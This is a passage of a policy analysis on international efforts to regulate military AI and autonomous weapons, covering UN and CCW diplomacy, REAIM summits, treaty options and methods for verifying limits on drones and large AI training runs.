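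The verb in a mandate may not matter much. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the resulting binding treaty. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, while the CCW's mandate leaves the form of the outcome, the most disputed question, to a group in which any party can block a decision.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The case for calling it progress rests largely on a comparison with 2021, when the parties told the experts to consider "possible measures" and gave them ten days. Now the experts have to develop an instrument by a deadline, starting from a text that American and Russian diplomats have already accepted. Even if the result is voluntary, a shared list of tests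 and limits could help weapons reviewers who now work out alone what an autonomous weapon needs.

Critics compare the outcome with UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states were content to talk for a 14th year while the weapons enabled atrocities. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Disputes over procedure also prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were following the convention's existing rules.

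The critics have the stronger case on the main issue. The disagreement over binding rules has not changed since 2021, and the states that opposed them then can still veto them in 2028. If the group keeps meeting for ten days a year, it will have 20 days to change their minds. The agreed text is a gain, but opponents showed in the September talks that they can remove parts of such a text on the last night.

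### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. The Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes first, and the full Assembly votes later. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
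|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal talks in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the CCW text "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | Negotiation of an instrument |

The number of states in support has hardly changed, but the requests have become stronger, from a report in 2023 to negotiations in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the 2024 resolution did not order negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. The New York talks the next year included countries outside the CCW and could cover subjects that the CCW tends to leave out, such as human rights law and the spread of weapons to armed groups.

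Fewer governments are ready to act than these majorities suggest, because they give up almost nothing by voting for a resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the main campaign for a ban, counts 130 countries that support a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch counts 76 that want to move to negotiations now, which is still many more than the 42 that called for them in a joint statement in September 2025.

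The Assembly passes separate resolutions on military AI in general, which also cover decision-support systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote on the 2025 resolution as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The resolution had a modest practical effect, setting up informal exchanges in Geneva about opportunities, risks and possible next steps.

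Another 2025 resolution called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Seven of the nine have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so at least four of the six that voted no have made that promise. They may have objected to the text's reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or to its covering the systems that inform a launch decision as well as the decision itself.

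### REAIM and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to discuss all military AI, including targeting software such as Maven, which the CCW talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out. Governments attend alongside companies and researchers, and no participant can veto the final text.

| Summit | Final text | States endorsing | United States | China |
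|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Principles for responsible use | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

Around 2,500 experts and industry leaders attended the summit in The Hague, where governments agreed to set up a global commission on military AI. Rights groups quoted in Gizmodo's *First-Ever International Killer Robots Summit Was a Human Rights Flop* called the results "feeble" because the summit did not seriously discuss limiting AI weapons. The Seoul text was more concrete, covering risk assessment and human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it.

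The A Coruña summit was a clear setback. Only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the text at first, and the later total of 45 is still well below those of the earlier summits. The United States and China both accepted a voluntary text in 2023 but neither did in 2026, even though such texts are supposed to be easy for great powers to accept. This makes it hard to argue against a treaty on the grounds that voluntary rules would keep the main powers involved.

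The United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI at the 2023 summit. The declaration calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", much like the Pentagon's directive, and sets no penalty for states that ignore it. Its supporters could say that it spread American testing and oversight standards to dozens of armed forces, including some that may have had no such policy. Stop Killer Robots objected that the declaration allowed autonomous weapons without setting any limits that states must not cross.

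The United States does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration, but the text seems to have little influence on US policy now. The Trump administration has removed Biden's list of forbidden uses, voted against the UN resolution on military AI and did not endorse the A Coruña text. The 57 other states that had endorsed the declaration by November 2024 can still follow it, though the United States no longer leads the effort.

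### A treaty without the main military powers

States that want binding rules can seek them without waiting for consensus in the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, the UN has to convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65, and Human Rights Watch counts 70 parties that already support negotiations, so there seem to be enough votes. The conference would still have to agree on its decision-making rules, and opponents would surely press for consensus.

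The other option is to take the issue outside the CCW, as campaigners did with landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited any willing government to negotiate a ban, and 14 months later more than 120 states signed one. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join, but trade in the mines nearly stopped and some states that had not joined changed their policies. States banned cluster munitions in a similar way in 2008.

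One objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that the countries that build most of them would not join. Suppose those countries cause 80% of the harm. A strict treaty that they ignored, but that halved the harm other countries cause, would reduce total harm by 10%, so a weak rule that everyone followed and that reduced total harm by 15% would do more good. But if the strict treaty also shamed the outsiders into causing 7% less harm, it would reduce the total by 15.6%, slightly more than the weak rule. The choice therefore depends on how much a treaty influences states that refuse to join it.

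The landmine ban suggests that a treaty can have a large influence, but the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons suggests that it can have almost none. A majority of states negotiated the nuclear treaty through the General Assembly, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Armies could replace landmines with other weapons fairly easily, whereas nuclear powers think their survival depends on their bombs. Autonomous weapons probably fall between the two. Ukraine's drone makers would find them much harder to give up than mines, and Ukraine would have to agree to a treaty while Russia stayed outside it.

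Even the landmine ban has weakened under that kind of pressure. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared an attack by a country that had never joined. Any state in their position would think hard before giving up autonomous weapons alone. Campaigners could reply that the ban still has more than 150 members, most of which have no such neighbour, and that cheap guidance modules will soon be within reach of almost any army or militia. A treaty among those members could discourage sales to them, whatever Moscow does. ("Could rivals agree on limits to AI and check that they are kept?" covers how anyone would check.)

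A credible threat to leave could also help the talks in Geneva. At present, a state that opposes a binding protocol can get what it wants by blocking one. If the 76 states were ready to write their own treaty in 2028, blocking would instead lead to a stricter text drafted without the blocking state. Russia already argues that discussing autonomous weapons outside the CCW would be counterproductive, which suggests that it would prefer other states not to negotiate separately.

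## Could rivals agree on limits to AI and check that they are kept?

A state willing to keep a safeguard if its rival does needs a way to check that the rival is keeping it. Governments partly solved this problem for missiles and nuclear material by using satellites, cameras and inspectors. Several bodies now deal with AI as a whole, but none can carry out inspections, and those the UN has set up do not cover military AI.

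### Forums without inspectors

| Body or proposal | What it does or would do | Power to inspect | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel, 2025 | 40 experts assess AI's risks and benefits | None | Excluded |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2025 | Governments discuss how to govern AI | None | Excluded |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Countries and companies promise tests and shared warnings | None | Not among its main commitments |
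| Guterres's framework, proposed November 2026 | Would manage AI risks worldwide | "Independent and credible oversight", still undefined | Unclear |
| Agency like the IAEA, proposed since 2023 | Would inspect developers of the most capable AI | Yes | Up to the states that create it |

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue together by consensus, which the EU's delegate said sent "a strong signal to the world", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. That consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States voted against the panel's list of experts, joined only by Paraguay.

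Military AI is outside the Dialogue's remit, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave his strongest warning about it when the Dialogue met in Geneva in July, according to Africanews' *UN Secretary-General calls for AI regulation* (2026). On 23 November he asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight. His term ends at the end of the year, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*, so a successor will have to do most of the persuading. A few days before Guterres made his request, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation"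 of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Paris Call has more substance, partly because companies signed it. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that six countries (France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed it on 9 November. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down. The signatories will put non-sensitive test results in a public repository, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The tests will focus on cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

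The declaration's commitments are voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Still, a habit of letting outsiders test models would help anyone who later wanted to make such testing mandatory.

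Even civilian AI divides the UN. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. (The Russian newspaper Kommersant put the abstentions at 42.) The draft supports the panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies, and the EU objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Because the dispute was about other things, the vote is weak evidence about whether these states could agree on limits, though it does show that they would start with little trust.

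In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an AI agency with real powers, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Guterres welcomed the idea. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites, take samples, and install cameras and seals, and the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council. Some developing countries distrust the comparison. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that these countries asked whether "safety" was a way to block their access. They suspected a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let five states keep their bombs. An AI agency that kept today's leading countries ahead would face the same complaint, though Dwan sees more agreement on safety now than there was then.

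The comparison also has a technical weakness. The IAEA can do its job because a bomb needs a physical ingredient, and its inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make one. An AI model is a file, so inspectors cannot weigh it, and anyone who has it can copy it.

### From a rule to a check

To make a rule that others can check, negotiators have to decide exactly what it limits, identify evidence that a violation would leave, and agree on who may look for it. They also have to accept whatever else inspectors learn during their work. This is often the hardest condition to meet, because inspectors are usually foreign experts whose governments want that information.

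| What the rule limits | Trace | Who could look | What a look exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Large holes and building work | Any state with good satellites | Very little |
| Drones that pick out people to attack | Software inside the drone | An inspector holding the drone | How to jam or deceive it |
| Hasty human review of targets | Records at headquarters | An inspector inside headquarters | Target lists and intelligence sources |
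| Training of very large AI models | Chips, electricity and heat | Satellites, then inspectors on site | Model designs and customers' data |

A minimum standard of review for each target would probably do the most for civilians, but it is about the hardest rule to check. An army could hand over records showing that an officer spent half an hour on every target, but the records wouldn't show whether the officer spent that time looking at a recent image.

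### A silo and a drone

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers without letting inspectors into either country. Each counted the other's silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide silos from them. This worked because silos take many months to dig and cannot be moved.

A permitted drone and a forbidden one can differ only in their software. For example, a treaty might allow drones that follow a target a soldier has chosen, like the Kolibri, but ban drones that search for people by themselves. Both could have the same camera, motors and $100 guidance module. An inspector could take a drone apart and compute a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, then compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version.

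Inspectors could keep costs down by checking only a sample of the drones. If 1% of an army's 10,000 drones carried forbidden software, checking 100 at random would give a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 would give a 95% chance. But the army could load the approved software before the inspection and the forbidden software afterwards, and then inspectors would find nothing even if they checked every drone.

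Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states should check attacks instead of weapons. An army would save the video and the operator's commands for each strike and release only a digital fingerprint of this record. It would keep the record itself secret unless someone claimed that no human had chosen the target. The army would then have to produce the record, and the fingerprint would show whether it had been altered since the day of the strike.

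This scheme is clever and wouldn't need new science, but it has two weaknesses. An army can fail to register a strike, which would be hard to notice in a war with thousands of drone attacks, or it can register a false record from the start. The scheme would catch a generally honest army that wanted to cover up one bad strike, but probably not a government that had decided to cheat.

Wreckage is the other source of evidence. Ukrainian investigators did not need Moscow's permission to inspect the remains of a Russian drone and conclude that it had chosen its own target, but they could do so only after it had killed three people.

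### Why a large computing site is easier

Training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A site with 100,000 of them uses well over 100 megawatts including cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes. It needs its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, both visible in satellite images. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, though they would also need access to China's own chip plants.

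Counting chips shows where the computing power is, but not how it is being used. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and inspectors would check the fingerprints from randomly chosen chips against that record, partly by rerunning short stretches of the training.

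Suppose a company secretly uses 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips for a forbidden model. If inspectors check only 30 chips at random, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. This is far easier than checking the drones, because a training run worth forbidding has to be big, and its owner can't disguise what 10,000 chips were used for if the fingerprints are hard to forge.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to get past all six. But according to the paper, nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. The part nearest to use is fairly modest. In December 2025 Nvidia had software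 that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from signal travel times, and customers could choose whether to install it.

A rule on computing power also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a banned model after five years with about 3% of the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would therefore require states to monitor any group of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent. Sixteen such chips fit in two servers, which satellites could not see in a basement, so checking computing sites would lose its main advantage.

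Inspections could also expose files worth billions. Nuclear arms control offers a partial answer. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the details. The equivalent for AI is a sealed device that reports only whether the training stayed within the rules. Both governments would have to trust the device, though, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

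A larger problem for AI in security is that these checks mostly cover other kinds of AI. A limit on training the biggest models could slow the arrival of more dangerous ones, but it would not affect a drone's image-recognition program, which needs few chips, or Maven, which already works. Armies would also ask to exempt their own data centres, where the most worrying models might be.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

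In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side offered a way to check this, and it's hard to imagine one. The promise is fairly credible anyway, because few leaders would want to hand that decision to software, but it doesn't cover the software that warns them of an attack. Guterres went further in November 2026, telling the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear command and control is a recipe for disaster, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Cần lập rào chắn an toàn cho AI*.

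In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* also reports that Trump wanted little change, saying of the technology before the summit, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

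The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. On the same day, however, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed up to a written joint declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

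Trump and Xi's agreement is a very weak limit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. More importantly, it would allow a person to launch an operation in which machines choose every target. The strikes on Iran that destroyed the school in Minab would have complied, because people ordered them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

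### Hotlines, warnings and rules of the road

The incident channel could matter more than the promise. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. According to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, made a similar comparison in September but added that most governments have no AI department, so it isn't obvious whom to call. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

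A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

Suppose an American naval drone fires on a Chinese ship because of a software fault. China would be more likely to believe a message calling it an accident if the United States also accepted a military disadvantage. The navy could, for example, ground every drone with the same software for 48 hours. Chinese radar could partly confirm this, and a country starting a war would be unlikely to do it. It would be better to agree on such a step beforehand than to devise it during the crisis.

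The two navies could also agree on how their drones behave. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their warships would stop manoeuvring dangerously close to each other and simulating attacks. Neither side needed inspections, because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. A rule could, for example, bar uncrewed vessels from coming within two kilometres of crewed ones. Neither side would have to reveal its software, and the other would notice a breach within minutes. The rule might also stop two fleets that follow secret rules from provoking each other in a loop.

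Exchanging test methods is slower and can't show that anyone runs the tests, but it might still spread useful methods. If Chinese engineers found that bad weather makes a common kind of targeting software confuse ferries with warships, China would have its own reasons to want the US Navy to know.

### Treaties with no inspectors

Two weapons bans without inspectors had very different results. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held well. The Chinese company Norinco was already advertising such a weapon when states negotiated the ban, yet blinding lasers have not become a normal part of war. Armies lost little by giving them up, because they could usually shoot a soldier who was close enough to blind, and lasers for aiming and measuring distance stayed legal. Regular violations would also have left many witnesses with damaged eyes.

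The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, failed in its most important case. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Moscow blamed bad meat. Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. States tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement, arguing that it would expose company secrets without catching cheats. Both objections would apply equally to inspections of software.

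Nuclear inspection has done better, though it has failed too. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Iraqi site at Tuwaitha and approved what Iraq had declared there, while secret weapons work went on in nearby buildings. The agency then wrote stricter rules that let inspectors look for undeclared activities, though states can choose whether to accept these rules. In North Korea, inspectors' samples suggested in 1992 that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. It still tested a bomb in 2006, because other states never found a response that would stop it.

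Human control of nuclear launches resembles the laser ban, since states mostly want to keep the limit anyway. A ban on software that hunts for people looks more like the germ-weapons treaty, because the software is useful, easy to hide and similar to legitimate programs, such as one that finds earthquake survivors. But its use should be easier to detect than a stock of germ weapons, which can sit in a freezer for decades. To gain much from drones that run the software, an army has to fly them at an enemy, who will collect the wreckage.

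### Would cheats win?

Sceptics think that agreements like these would constrain the states that keep their word and help the ones that don't. An American general who broke a treaty would be much more likely than a Chinese or Russian one to face a leak, a lawsuit or a hearing in Congress. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the outside world took well over a decade to learn its full extent.

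The two-state example from "Why would military rivalry erode safeguards?" helps test this argument. With an accident cost of 1, a state that secretly drops its safeguard gets +1 instead of 0. If the rival finds out and drops its own, the state that cheated gets −2. The standard for detection is therefore not demanding, because cheating leaves a state worse off on average once the chance of discovery is above one in three.

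But a government deciding whether to sign considers what would happen if the other side cheated anyway. An honest state whose rival cheats unnoticed gets −7. If the chance of discovery is one in three, the honest state can expect about −5.3, far worse than the −2 it would get from an open race. Its expected result comes close to that, at −2.5, only when the chance of discovery is about 90%. Checks good enough to deter a cheat may therefore be much too weak to reassure an honest state, and many disputes over verification probably arise from this gap.

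Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for President Reagan, used a more practical standard. He thought checks were good enough if they revealed any militarily important violation in time for the other side to respond and cancel the gain. Being cheated isn't always a disaster. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 and lost no war over it, even though the Soviet Union cheated, presumably because American nuclear weapons deterred an attack anyway. If Abiri is right that leads in large AI models vanish within months, a secret training run wouldn't gain a country much either. But Kyiv would be foolish to rely on Moscow's word about software used at the front in Ukraine.

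A rule on how close a drone may come to a crewed ship easily meets Nitze's standard. A rule on giant data centres might meet it within a few years, if engineers build the devices and governments allow them to be installed. A rule that officers must study every target for half an hour falls far short of it, so a government that wants one will have to adopt it without knowing whether its rival has done the same.
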